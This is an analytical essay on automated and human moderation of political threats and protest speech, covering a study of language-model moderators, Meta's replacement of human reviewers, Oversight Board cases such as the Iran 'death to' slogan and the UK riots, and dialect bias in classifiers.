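Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models can substantially outperform Bluesky's system, and by F1 they do. Bluesky's system missed 88% of the violations but flagged no permitted posts. Gemini flagged about one permitted post for each additional violation it caught, and GPT-5.6 flagged almost three. Gemini is therefore a better choice than Bluesky's system only for a company that considers a missed violation at least as bad as a wrongful flag. The random set contained fewer than 30 violations, so a few different verdicts would change these scores noticeably.

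When the models were given only one-sentence definitions of the labels, they flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions cut the flagging rate roughly in half and raised F1 by up to 25%. A platform that gives its model a summary of the policy instead of the full text can therefore expect it to remove more lawful speech.

Examples worked about as well as instructions for Gemini, with an F1 of 0.59. For Gemma 4, they raised recall to 0.92 but lowered precision to 0.31. Judging all 4,000 posts with GPT-5.6 cost about $63 with the full policy and $2,000 with examples.

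Typical cases of each violation worked best as examples. When the researchers used the past cases most similar to the post under review, the models wrongly flagged 28.7% of permitted random posts, up from 13.6% with typical cases. The researchers suspect that similar examples led several models to match words and images superficially. This could be a particular problem for post A, the invitation to march on the ministry, because the violations most similar to it would probably be calls to gather for an attack.

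The scores are weak evidence of how well the models judge political speech. They combine nine kinds of violation, six of which concern sexual material, nudity, gore or self-harm, and the researchers give no separate accuracy for threats. The researchers also had to write part of the threat rule because Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' instructions. The four models in the table flagged none of the organisations' posts when given the full policy, but announcements from organisations such as universities rarely resemble the language of an angry crowd. The models and the annotators also saw each post without the conversation around it.

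### Political posts that divided the models

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually chose the same label. Several of the published disagreements involve political violence or hyperbole.

| Post | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Kill it with fire!", about a government | Safe: hyperbole about a government, not individuals | Threat: a call to destroy the government |
| Israel is a terrorist state that "should be wiped off the face of earth" | Threat: a wish that others die | Intolerance: hatred based on national and religious identity |
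| "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie" | Threat: advocacy of physical violence | Safe: a general political opinion |
| A wish that a bullet would hit the reader and everyone who shares a belief | Intolerance: a slur about disability | Threat: a wish for death or serious harm |

The first and third posts would stay up under one model and could come down under the other, although both models had the same policy. For the third post, Gemma relied on the policy's ban on advocating harm, and Qwen relied on the policy's protection for provocative political debate. Gemma's verdict is closer to Bluesky's rule, which covers advocacy as well as threats, while Qwen's is closer to US law, since *Brandenburg* protects a general argument that punching Nazis is good.

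Two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision in each case where the models disagreed, and their own agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). When one model had labelled a post rude and the other safe, they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. Many heated political posts may therefore have no agreed answer against which to measure a model's accuracy.

### A legal test as a checklist

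Bluesky's threat label covers threats, incitement and advocacy of harm together, so a model can apply it correctly without being able to tell the three apart. A company could separate them by turning a legal test into a list of questions, one for each element. The model would answer the questions, and ordinary software would combine the answers by a fixed rule.

For post C, the checklists for both incitement tests would end at the first question, because the post urges no action and doesn't target a national, racial or religious group. The true-threat rule requires more questions.

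| Question | What the four quoted words and "this" provide | What the model has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Who are "they"? | Only a pronoun | That the writer means the police |
| Does "pay" mean violence? | A word that also fits a lawsuit or an election | Which meaning the writer had in mind |
| Does the writer intend to take part? | A prediction that names nobody who will act | Who would carry it out |
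| Would readers take it as a serious threat? | No weapon, plan or obvious joke | Who will read it and what they know about the writer |
| Was the writer aware of that risk? | Nothing | The writer's state of mind |

A checklist that accepts only yes or no can turn a series of uncertain answers into a definite verdict. Suppose the conversation shows that "they" are the police, and the model estimates a 60% chance of yes for the second question and for each of the three after it, assuming yes to the ones before. It would answer yes four times, and the software would record a true threat. But the probability that all four answers are correct is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%.

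Allowing a third answer, "cannot tell", would avoid this. It would also show the company what to look for. If the writer had spent the morning discussing a lawsuit, the second question would have an answer, and if they had posted a picture of an officer's house, the fourth and fifth might. But most angry posts would end up in the "cannot tell" group, and the company would have to pay people to review them or leave them up.

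Even a perfect set of answers would apply only to the test being used. A post that isn't a true threat under US law may still break Meta's broader rule, so a company needs a separate checklist for each standard and has to tell the user which one it applied.

### Reasons given after the verdict

An LLM moderator can give a fluent reason for any label, but that reason may not describe what caused the model to choose it. Majumdar and colleagues asked for explanations only after the model had chosen a label, and told it to justify the final decision without describing its reasoning or the alternatives. This is a sensible way to get a short notice for a user, but a model that has already returned "threat" will tend to defend that label, whatever led to it.

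Gemma's explanation for labelling "Kill it with fire!" as "safe" was partly that the target was a government rather than individuals. A state isn't an individual either, yet Gemma labelled the post about Israel a threat. Treating the two posts differently is defensible, because wiping a country off the earth implies killing the people who live there. But Gemma's explanation of the first label doesn't mention this, so a user who relied on it would wrongly expect Gemma to label the post about Israel safe.

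Qwen's explanation for the same post has a different fault. It describes the post as calling for a state's destruction because of national and religious identity, but the post doesn't mention religion, and its stated complaint is terrorism. Qwen may have inferred the motive from what it had learned about similar posts. A user who received that explanation would be accused of something they hadn't written.

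Across the posts that Bluesky had labelled, the rules that Gemma and Qwen quoted were more alike when the models gave the same label (a rank correlation of 0.82) than when they gave different labels (0.58). This difference would be expected if the rules determined the labels, but equally if each model chose a label first and then selected a rule to support it, so the correlations can't show which happened.

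A better test is to change the feature cited in the explanation and run the post again. If a model's explanation for its verdict on post C is a grievance against the police, a tester can replace the police with a rival football team. If the verdict stays the same, the police were not essential to it. The tester can also change something the explanation doesn't mention, such as the dialect or the name of a political movement. If that reverses the verdict, the explanation left out a real cause.

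Asking the model for its reasons before its verdict may help, because it can then draw on them when it generates the verdict. The reasons can still omit something that influenced the verdict, so the company would still need to run the same tests. Even an unreliable explanation is useful to a user who appeals. If it cites religion, for example, the user can point out that the post never mentioned religion.

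### Meta replaces human reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI enforcement systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Meta didn't name the technology in its announcement, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes tools built on large language models. Meta said the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and can adapt quickly to slang and coded words.

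Meta's early published results cover scams and sexual solicitation but not incitement, threats or protest. The systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also detected twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Scams and sexual solicitation are easier to recognise than veiled threats.

The change came sooner than "the next few years." By June, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, according to a Financial Times report cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (2026). Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of reviews for some kinds of violation by the end of 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized the same report in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributing the figure of one half to people familiar with the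 matter and adding that the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year.

Meta itself told the Financial Times that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Since these are averages, they could hide worse decisions about politics. Imagine a million reviews, of which 5% concern political speech:

| | Human errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|
| 950,000 other reviews | 47,500 (5%) | 38,000 (4%) |
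| 50,000 political reviews | 5,000 (10%) | 7,500 (15%) |
| Total | 52,500 | 45,500 |

In this hypothetical case, the model makes 13% fewer errors overall but 50% more on political speech. No evidence shows that this has happened at Meta, but the published average doesn't rule it out. Meta has not published error rates on political speech for its models or the people they replaced.

Using AI to measure prevalence, as Meta plans, could hide such mistakes, because the measuring model may misclassify the same slogans that the enforcement model does. People would have to recheck a sample independently.

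Meta employees have described worse results than the averages suggest. In November 2026 the Guardian reported their warnings that replacing moderators was causing errors with broad political consequences. According to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24's summary, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two-thirds, leaving "skeleton teams". The employees said the tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and quickly removed legitimate posts whose writers had few ways to appeal. Some also suggested that an opaque system could hide the reasons for a contentious decision.

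Meta denied political bias and said that users could appeal. The employees are well placed to see failures, but their accounts don't show how common those failures are, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs may be readier to criticise the replacement. Meta has a financial interest in presenting the change as a success. Both sides could be right, since a system can improve on average and still fail in the political cases that employees remember.

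Automated mistakes can also come from systems other than language models that read posts against a policy. Wallace reports that Meta eventually blamed its network security systems for suspending the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, in October 2026. Meta can provide quick human review under court scrutiny. That year, it told Brazil's electoral court that a person would check any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, but that promise doesn't cover protest organisers.

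### The Oversight Board's hopes and questions

Shortly after Meta announced its plan in March, the Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed it with reservations. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that the plan could bring significant benefits if it met its goals, including fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users.

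The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026) adds that language models could find violations on a scale that people and older classifiers can't manage. They could also improve moderation in languages with little training data and spare reviewers some disturbing material.

The Board is concerned about bias, hallucinations (made-up statements), and poor understanding of sarcasm, humour and coded language. It also questions whether the systems can protect human rights in a crisis, when a platform most needs to act quickly and the meaning of a slogan can change from one day to the next. The Board has called for independent oversight during the transition and for enough data to assess how well the systems work.

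The Oversight Board is now preparing guidance for the whole industry and has asked the public for evidence. Its questions include how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders should test and audit these systems. The Board can also draw on early access to Meta's new system. Because that access is confidential, the guidance's value to outsiders will depend on how much of the evidence Meta allows the Board to publish.

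## Rhetorical threats, coded threats and calls to gather

Rhetorical threats, coded (or veiled) threats and calls to gather are especially hard to classify. The Oversight Board's decisions are the most detailed public record of how Meta handles all three, because the Board can question the company and read its internal guidance. The Board picks its cases, so its decisions can't show how often Meta gets such posts wrong.

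### "Death to Khamenei"

In mid-July 2022 someone posted a cartoon of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's Supreme Leader, in a public Facebook group supporting freedom for Iran. His beard formed a fist gripping a blindfolded, chained woman in a hijab. The Farsi caption read "marg bar" the "anti-women Islamic government" and its "filthy leader Khamenei". *Marg bar* literally means "death to", but Iranians also use it to mean "down with", and protesters had been chanting the slogan since at least 2017. The post appeared days before the National Day of Hijab and Chastity, a government celebration of compulsory veiling that critics use for protests.

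Another user reported the post as hate speech. A human reviewer decided it broke the violence and incitement rule instead, and Meta removed it, according to the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023). The removal put a strike on the author's account, which triggered two restrictions. The author could not post anything on Facebook for seven days, and could not post, comment or invite people in groups for 30 days. Meta notified the author only of the first restriction.

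The author appealed within hours. Meta's software did not prioritize the appeal and later closed it unread. In its notice, Meta blamed a shortage of reviewers due to COVID-19. The author then appealed to the Board. After the Board chose the case, Meta looked at the post again and restored it in August, when the National Day had passed and both restrictions had run in full.

Meta generally allows "death to X" as hyperbole, but a confidential guide made an exception for "high-risk persons", including heads of state, candidates for that office, activists and journalists. Reviewers had to remove any post that combined "death to" with such a person, whatever else was in it. The public rules mentioned neither the exception nor the list. The reviewer had followed the guide, so the Board blamed the guidance rather than calling the removal an enforcement error.

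Meta restored the cartoon under its newsworthiness allowance, which lets a post that breaks a rule stay up if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. A narrow allowance covers one post, while a scaled allowance covers every use of a phrase, normally for a limited time. Only Meta's internal policy teams can grant either kind. They had granted scaled allowances for this slogan three times, during protests over fuel prices in 2019, during protests over water shortages in 2021, and around Iran's 2021 election.

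In 2022 Meta gave the cartoon only a narrow allowance, so an identical post by someone else could still be removed. Meta told the Board that it had become more hesitant after public criticism of an earlier decision to permit "death to" statements in a crisis. It granted just 68 newsworthiness allowances worldwide in the year to June 2022.

Meta's other exceptions in Iran that year are hard to reconcile with the removal. In May it told its specialist teams not to add a strike when they removed the slogan, but ordinary reviewers could not waive the strike. A prominent account whose posts went to the specialists could avoid the penalty that the cartoon's author received. In September, after Jina Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police and protests spread across the country, Meta allowed the phrase "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother". Taken literally, that phrase is a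 threat by the speaker to commit violence, which "death to Khamenei" is not.

### Why the Board rejected a universal rule

The Board ruled that the cartoon did not break the policy, so it needed no allowance. Using the Rabat factors, the Board found that the author was not a public figure, did not intend a call to violence and was unlikely to cause violence. But it declined to say that "death to" is always harmless.

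The Board's main counterexample was "marg bar Salman Rushdie". It uses the same Farsi phrase, but the novelist was the subject of a fatwa, a religious ruling that called for his death, and an attacker had recently tried to kill him. The Board's other example was the riot in Washington on 6 January 2021. Politicians there were plainly in danger, and English speakers are less likely than Farsi speakers to understand "death to" as a slogan.

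For posts about heads of state, the Board wanted reviewers to consider the phrase's past use, whether the post as a whole criticised a government, and whether it appeared during protests or under a regime that represses dissent. Much of this can be written into guidance in advance. Meta had already studied the slogan and exempted it three times, so it could have given any reviewer or program the missing fact in a sentence.

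Presuming that the slogan is rhetorical will sometimes protect someone who means it. The risk is modest because someone with a real plan may also mention a weapon, place or time, and Meta's other rules on threats would still apply to those details.

On 23 January 2023 Meta began allowing the slogan in the context of the protests, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader* (2023). It also searched for earlier removals and reversed the associated strikes. The Board later found about 30% more public posts containing the slogan on Instagram after its decision than before, and no significant difference on Facebook, according to Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* (2025).

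Few recommendations on political speech have a measured result. The Instagram increase is consistent with fewer wrongful removals, but people may also have written the slogan more often because events changed or because they no longer feared a penalty. The Board relied on CrowdTangle, a Meta research tool that covered only larger public accounts and held no data on removed posts. Meta's removal records would be better evidence of whether wrongful removals fell. When the Board asked how accurately Meta enforced the policy in Farsi, the company answered only in part.

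### "Drop dead" in Japanese

Meta made a similar mistake in Japan a year after the Iran decision. In January 2024 a user of Threads, Meta's text-based network, replied to a post about a fundraising scandal in Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's party. The user demanded an explanation to parliament, added "hah", and included hashtags that the Oversight Board's *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister* translates as "die tax evasion glasses" and "die filthshit glasses". The word used in the hashtags, *shi-ne*, means "die" or "drop dead", but people mostly use it to express anger.

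One person reported the reply, which had no likes. About three weeks later a reviewer removed it as a threat, and a second reviewer rejected the appeal. According to Meta, both spoke Japanese and knew the local politics. Meta reversed the decision after the Board took the case.

There was reason for caution, because a gunman had assassinated the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 and a man had thrown a pipe bomb at a Kishida campaign event in 2023. But the Board's experts saw no clear link between online threats and those attacks. The reply itself also included the demand for a parliamentary explanation, so a system could have understood it without any hidden context.

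Meta's *Statements About the Japanese Prime Minister* (2024) explains that the company removes calls for a high-risk person's death only if they use the phrase "death to", and this reply used "die". On that account, the reviewers misapplied the rule. The Board blamed the reviewers' instructions more, because they don't let reviewers assess whether a threat is credible. Both explanations are plausible, since reviewers who learn to look for a call for death and a target will probably stop once they find them.

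Basing the rule on an English phrase also treats languages unequally. The ban covers the usual Farsi slogan, which translates as "death to", but not the usual Japanese insult, which translates as "die". Meta admitted that the distinction is hard to maintain when the meanings overlap in the original language.

The Board considered letting only Meta's specialists enforce the "death to" rule, but decided against it because more real death threats would stay up. There are far fewer specialists than ordinary reviewers, and they see only posts that someone brings to their attention. The Board instead asked for guidance that lets ordinary reviewers consider language and local context. It also warned that when reviewers remove figurative speech under a rigid rule, software trained on their decisions can repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

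### Four removals in the summer of 2025

In July and August 2025, Meta removed four more criticisms of people in power or their admirers. The Oversight Board's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026) covers all four, and a Meta document of the same title and year confirms that the company removed them in error and restored them.

| Country | Wording, in translation | Meta's later reading |
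|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | "This Nazi Isaias", meaning Eritrea's president, "should be eliminated" | He should leave office |
| Pakistan | "May Allah damn these corrupt and conscienceless officers" | A prayer that expresses disdain for officials |
| Ukraine | Leaders will be "judged and beaten harshly", by their actions rather than their words | Criticism of their conduct of the war |
| Italy | Performers should play football with Mussolini's head, and his admirers should go to Piazzale Loreto | A reference to past violence, with no imminent risk |

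Meta first translated the Pakistani post as "May Allah drown those bastards", and later changed "drown" to "damn". The first version is a wish for people to die, and Meta's definition of a threat includes hopes and aspirations, so anyone relying on that translation had some reason to remove the post. Even with "drown", though, the line was a prayer, in a post about bribery and poverty that ended with a crying emoji. A better translation would have shown that the user was asking God to condemn people, not kill them, but Meta hasn't said whether the mistranslation caused the removal.

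The Ethiopian comment is harder to interpret. Its author hoped for peace between Ethiopia and Eritrea but also supported Ethiopia's claim to an Eritrean port, and "eliminated" is a common euphemism for killing. Meta relied on the fact that people in the region often discuss whether President Isaias Afwerki should lose power. That makes it more likely, though not certain, that the author meant he should lose power without violence.

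The Italian comment refers to Piazzale Loreto, the Milan square where a crowd saw Mussolini's corpse on display in April 1945. Meta counted the reference as a threat signal, the first half of its test for veiled threats, but found no imminent danger to Mussolini's admirers. The commenter later called it a "friendly antifa comment". If the comment itself had contained the word "antifa", the internal rule that The Intercept described in 2026 might have led to the opposite result, because under that rule a reference to historical violence is enough.

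The Board treated the four cases as more evidence of over-enforcement against rhetorical speech. Three years after the Iran decision, Meta was still reporting progress on the recommendation to explain publicly when users may say "death to" a head of state.

### A bloodied portrait in Peru

Reviewers can miss coded threats. In July 2024, on a day of protests against Peru's government, a Facebook user posted a headshot of a well-known human rights defender that had been altered, probably with AI, to show blood running down her face. The caption hinted at financial wrongdoing by non-governmental organisations and accused them of encouraging violent protests. It did not name her or threaten anyone.

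According to the Oversight Board's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*, a user reported the post, a human reviewer found no violation, and Meta's systems automatically closed the user's appeal. One of the outside organisations that Meta calls Trusted Partners then warned the company about the post. Meta disabled the author's account, but only because they had several accounts under the same or similar names.

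Meta still saw no threat when the Board took the case. It argued that the woman was smiling slightly and had no visible wounds, so the picture probably meant that she had "blood on her hands". The Board replied that she was smiling because someone had altered a professional portrait, that her hands were not in the picture, and that the blood flowed as if from a head wound.

Two facts outside the post, both of which Meta could have found, supported the Board's reading. The woman was recognisable to many Peruvians, which an online image search would have revealed. The author was an influential member of La Resistencia, a group that had attacked human rights organisations while making similar accusations against them. The UN human rights office had documented several of those attacks.

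The first reviewer was not allowed to use them because Meta lets only its specialist teams apply the rule on veiled threats. The Board found that ordinary reviewers also had no way to pass the post on to those teams. The specialists did not fully investigate because the account was already gone and the work would have taken too many resources.

The Board unanimously found a veiled threat. Some members thought the special rule was unnecessary because the picture and caption together were an open call for violence. Their view would let ordinary reviewers remove such images, but it could also lead to the removal of political cartoons that show politicians covered in blood.

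By contrast, the Oversight Board found neither a direct nor a veiled threat in a post that accused a Philippine politician of corruption and used pictures of his children, several of whom appeared to be minors. The Board understood the words as a vow to expose corruption. An accusation and a photograph are not enough by themselves to make a post a threat. The Peruvian post also showed simulated injuries and came from a member of a group with a record of attacks.

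### Measuring errors in coded threats

Meta told the Oversight Board that it didn't count how many posts it reviewed as possible veiled threats, so the number it missed was unknown. The Board recommended an annual assessment of false negatives for threats against human rights defenders and false positives for political speech.

Meta's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025) calls an accuracy assessment "challenging" because each decision depends on regional, historical or situational facts. Meta offered to have its policy and specialist teams evaluate samples of the posts that reach the specialists. Its example of a coded threat is a message that someone "will pay for what they have done, I know where to find you". The first part is almost identical to post C, "They will pay for this", but the second adds a hint that the writer can reach the target.

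Meta has a point, because informed people can disagree about a coded threat even after studying the background. Such disagreement makes an assessment less precise but not impossible. Several experts could judge each post independently using the same evidence, and Meta could publish how often they agreed along with the error rates.

Checking only posts that reach specialists would miss most false negatives. Suppose users post 1,000 veiled threats, 100 reach the specialists, and the specialists correctly identify 90. Their decisions on those threats look 90% accurate, but 910 of the 1,000 threats stay up. To find the missed threats, Meta would have to sample posts that ordinary reviewers or software had left up, perhaps starting with posts about people known to be at risk. The Board reported in January 2026 that work on the recommendation was in progress.

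### "From the river to the sea"

Some phrases have several established meanings, and a reader may not know which one the writer intends. "From the river to the sea" refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which contains Israel and the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. According to the Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024), some people use it to call for equal rights, for Palestinian self-determination, for one state or two, or for an end to the war in Gaza. Others use it to call for Israel's violent destruction and the removal of its Jews. The phrase is older than Hamas, which adopted it in its 2017 charter.

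The Board reviewed three Facebook items from November 2023, soon after Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October and the start of Israel's military campaign in Gaza. One was a comment that included the phrase as a hashtag, along with hearts in the colours of the Palestinian flag. Another showed watermelon slices spelling out the phrase and had about eight million views. The third was a Canadian community organisation's statement of solidarity with Palestinians of all faiths, including "anti-Zionist Palestinian Jews". Meta had left all three up, and the whole Board agreed with that decision because none of them called for violence or praised Hamas.

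The members disagreed about posts with fewer clues. A minority wanted Meta to presume that the phrase glorifies Hamas unless the post clearly indicates otherwise. They argued that 7 October had changed its meaning and that many Jewish people now hear it as a defence of the killings. The majority rejected that presumption and a complete ban. It opposed even using the phrase to flag posts for review, which it thought would hinder protected political speech.

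A review trigger can cause harm even when a person makes the decision, because reviewers make mistakes and the trigger exposes everyone who uses the phrase to those mistakes. The Board's researchers counted 82,082 uses in English on public Facebook pages and groups in the roughly six months after the attack, up from 1,400 in the six months before. If reviewers saw all of those posts and wrongly removed 2%, a hypothetical rate, they would take down about 1,600 lawful posts.

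The majority's position also fits the available evidence better. Meta's staff examined posts with hashtags containing the phrase and found only a few violations, none because of the phrase. The Board's researchers found no post using the phrase that explicitly called for Jewish people's deaths, though Meta had probably already removed any such posts. The minority's fear about how Jewish readers understand the phrase is reasonable, but their understanding is weak evidence of what a particular writer means.

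Local law can override Meta's interpretation of the phrase. German authorities treat it as a Hamas slogan, and Meta restricted some posts in Germany at their request. One German court ruled that the phrase alone could not count as incitement because it has several meanings, but another declined to suspend a ban on using it at a demonstration.

### Three posts during the UK riots

On 29 July 2024 a teenager killed three girls at a dance workshop in Southport, England. False rumours spread that he was a Muslim asylum seeker, and from 30 July to 7 August rioters attacked mosques, police officers and hotels housing asylum seekers. Facebook users reported three posts from that period, which the Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025) describes:

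- A text post on 31 July called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where "migrants", "terrorists" and "scum" lived.
- An image posted on 4 August showed a giant white man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing smaller Muslim men. It gave a time and place for a protest in Newcastle on 10 August, with the hashtag "EnoughIsEnough" and the caption "Here we go again".
- An image on 31 July showed four Muslim men, one with a knife, chasing a crying blond toddler past Parliament while a plane flew towards Big Ben.

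Meta's automated systems left all three posts up, then confirmed those decisions when the users appealed. No person reviewed any of the posts until the Board selected the cases. Meta then removed the text post but kept both images up.

Missing the text post was a plain software error. The post urged arson and identified its targets, so a system could have recognised it as a call to violence without information about Southport. The riots made the post more dangerous and ruled out reading it as a joke, but it would have been a call to violence without them.

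The Newcastle image is a much harder case. Meta argued that it contained neither a threat nor a clear target. Because Meta's policy is meant to protect political speech around protests, the company said a call to gather broke the rule only if it contained a threat or a clear target, even during widespread disorder. That approach protects post A, the invitation to march on the ministry. An anti-racist group might have invited people to the same monument, and a rule against naming a time and place would have removed its post too.

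The Board found that Meta's view "strains credulity". It said the picture showed what the words left out, with Muslims as the target and a man attacking them, and the caption was an invitation to continue what had been happening for days. Organisers had used the hashtag to bring people to earlier riots.

The Board applied the Rabat factors to all three posts and gave most weight to context and the likelihood of harm. It said less about the speakers, their intent and the size of their audiences. It reasoned that during severe disorder even an obscure user's post could go viral and do great harm, although the Newcastle post had fewer than 1,000 views. This evidence is adequate for removing a post, but it would be weak for a prosecution, which would have to satisfy every factor. The Board was right about the image, because it is hard to see why someone planning a peaceful protest would advertise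 it with a picture of Muslims fleeing an attacker.

The deciding facts about the Newcastle image were the riots and the hashtag's history, and both were in the news. By 4 August, Meta could have briefed its reviewers on them or added a few lines about them to a model's instructions. A month earlier, the same image would still have been menacing, but it would have been much weaker evidence of a plan to riot.

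The toddler image gave no place or time. The Board found that it broke the separate rule on hateful conduct by portraying Muslims in general as criminals. Meta had taken it to refer to the man whom rumours falsely blamed for the Southport attack. The Board pointed out that the picture showed four men and a boy in London, while the attack involved one man and three girls in Southport.

### The Crisis Policy Protocol

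Meta has a procedure for changing its response when events raise the risk of violence. It announced the procedure in August 2022, after a Board recommendation and consultations with more than 50 outside experts. Meta's *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2022) describes it as a framework for assessing imminent harm and choosing policy or product measures, such as limits on messaging and on how widely content spreads.

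Meta activated the protocol in August 2024 and designated the whole UK a Temporary High-Risk Location from 6 to 20 August. During that time it removed calls to bring weapons anywhere in the UK or to force entry to high-risk locations. All three posts were already online when the designation began, eight days after the stabbings and one day before the riots ended.

The Board criticised the delay and asked Meta to choose core criteria that would trigger the protocol immediately. The Board was right that false rumours and calls to riot did much of their damage in the first days. But the two temporary bans would probably not have caught any of these posts. The Newcastle image didn't mention weapons or forced entry, and Meta's ordinary rules already covered the arson post. Other measures the Board suggested would have been more useful, such as searching for riot hashtags, sending the results to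 regional specialists and telling ordinary reviewers how to interpret them.

In *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025), Meta replied that it was assessing whether to change the triggers and wanted to balance speed with a principled decision. It also described a separate Crisis Assessment Framework and said it had launched an updated version in summer 2024. Under that framework, staff look for a rise in user or regulator reports, check whether standard detection tools are adequate, and look for gaps in enforcement.

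By the time reports rise, many people may already have seen a call to riot. But if any large, angry protest could automatically activate the protocol, Meta might tighten its rules on calls to gather just when people most need to organise. Meta said it had used the assessment framework during protests in Türkiye in March 2025, but did not explain how this affected protesters' posts. Meta (2026) also reports applying the Crisis Policy Protocol to the conflict in Kashmir in 2025.

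Crisis measures can also protect speech. In Iran, an early instruction to leave a known slogan up would have prevented wrongful removals. A good protocol would therefore list for reviewers which phrases have become more dangerous and which ones protesters are using rhetorically.

### Errors by software, reviewers and rules

| Case | Deciding fact outside the text | Could a system have had it? | Main source of the error |
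|---|---|---|---|
| Iran slogan | The phrase often means "down with" | Yes; Meta already knew | The rule |
| Japanese prime minister | "Die" is a common figurative insult | Yes | Reviewers, working under a rigid rule |
| Pakistan prayer | What the Urdu verb meant | Yes, with a better translation | Unclear; perhaps translation |
| Peru portrait | Who the woman was and what the author's group had done | Yes, after an investigation | A rule that kept reviewers from using context, then the specialists |
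| "From the river to the sea" | None; the rest of each post was enough | Not needed | None in these cases |
| UK arson post | None | Not needed | Software |
| Newcastle image | Recent riots and the hashtag's history | Yes, from the news | Software, then Meta's policy staff |

These cases could be decided without guessing what the author was thinking. The missing facts were mostly public, and some were already in Meta's files. That is encouraging for language models, which can take a page of background along with the policy. But someone has to choose, check and update those facts, and a government or an angry faction could try to supply false ones.

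The fix depends on what caused the error. Engineers can retrain a classifier that misses a call for arson, and a company can train its reviewers better. Neither helps when the rule itself is wrong, because a model that applied the rule perfectly would have removed the Iranian cartoon every time.

A company's statistics can also miss errors in the rule itself. If Meta rechecks removals against the same internal guidance, an auditor would count the cartoon's removal as correct. Meta's precision figures could look good while it removes thousands of harmless slogans under that guidance. To find such errors, auditors would need to judge some posts by the policy's stated purpose, preventing real violence, as well as by the reviewers' instructions.

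### Appeals that nobody read

Appeals should catch all three kinds of error, but software closed the appeals in the Iranian and Peruvian cases before anyone read them. It also closed the appeals against leaving up the three "river to the sea" items. In the UK cases, automated systems reviewed the platform's decisions and upheld them.

At the time of the Iran decision, Meta automatically closed appeals that scored too low on signals such as the type of content, how widely it was spreading, the severity of the violation and the age of the post. Meta also closed some user reports after 48 hours if its systems had not prioritized them. These signals suit a company with limited staff, but they can disadvantage protesters. Few people see a post that Meta removes quickly, so it may look unimportant, and its priority falls as it ages even though the protest is getting closer.

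The Board asked Meta to add two signals, the sensitivity of the topic and the probability that the removal was a mistake. In 2023 Meta said it had begun automatically restoring posts when a score indicated with high confidence that removing them was a mistake, and ranking the remaining appeals for review. These changes should help people whose posts Meta removed by misapplying a rule.

The error score may not help someone like the Iranian cartoon's author. If Meta trains it on decisions that follow the guidance, a removal that the guidance requires will look correct, and the appeal will rank low. Topic sensitivity is more useful for such posts because it can bring a political cartoon to a person's attention even when the software rates the removal as very likely correct. Meta declined to publish its criteria for ranking and closing appeals, saying it was too early to do so while the system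 was still changing.

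## Errors on minority dialects and less-resourced languages

A system that learns from past decisions also learns any tendency in them to judge one group's way of writing more harshly than another's. In 2019 two teams measured this bias against African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. Both teams tested classifiers much simpler than today's language models, but the cause they identified can affect any system that learns from labelled posts.

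### African American English in 2019

Most of the tweets had no information on their authors' race, so both teams inferred dialect from wording. They used a model that other researchers had trained on about 59 million tweets with known locations and census figures on who lived there. The model estimates how closely a tweet's vocabulary matches that of Black, white, Hispanic or Asian neighbourhoods, but it can't show that a particular author is Black.

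In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a simple classifier on each of five public datasets of abusive tweets. They then ran the classifiers on random samples from 1.1 million "black-aligned" tweets, by users whose vocabulary closely matched that of Black neighbourhoods, and from 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets.

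| Label (size of training dataset) | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (24,783 tweets) | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Hate speech (same dataset) | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Abusive (91,951) | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Sexism (6,909) | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Harassment (20,360) | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |

Racism was the only label clearly applied more often to white-aligned tweets, but the classifier flagged no more than 0.3% of either pool.

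A higher flag rate doesn't prove a higher error rate, because nobody had checked which of these tweets were abusive. The black-aligned pool contained more of the words the classifiers associated with abuse. To allow for this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank, and several reversed. But among tweets containing a common sexist insult, one classifier still labelled black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones. Word choice therefore explains much of the original gap, but probably not all of it.

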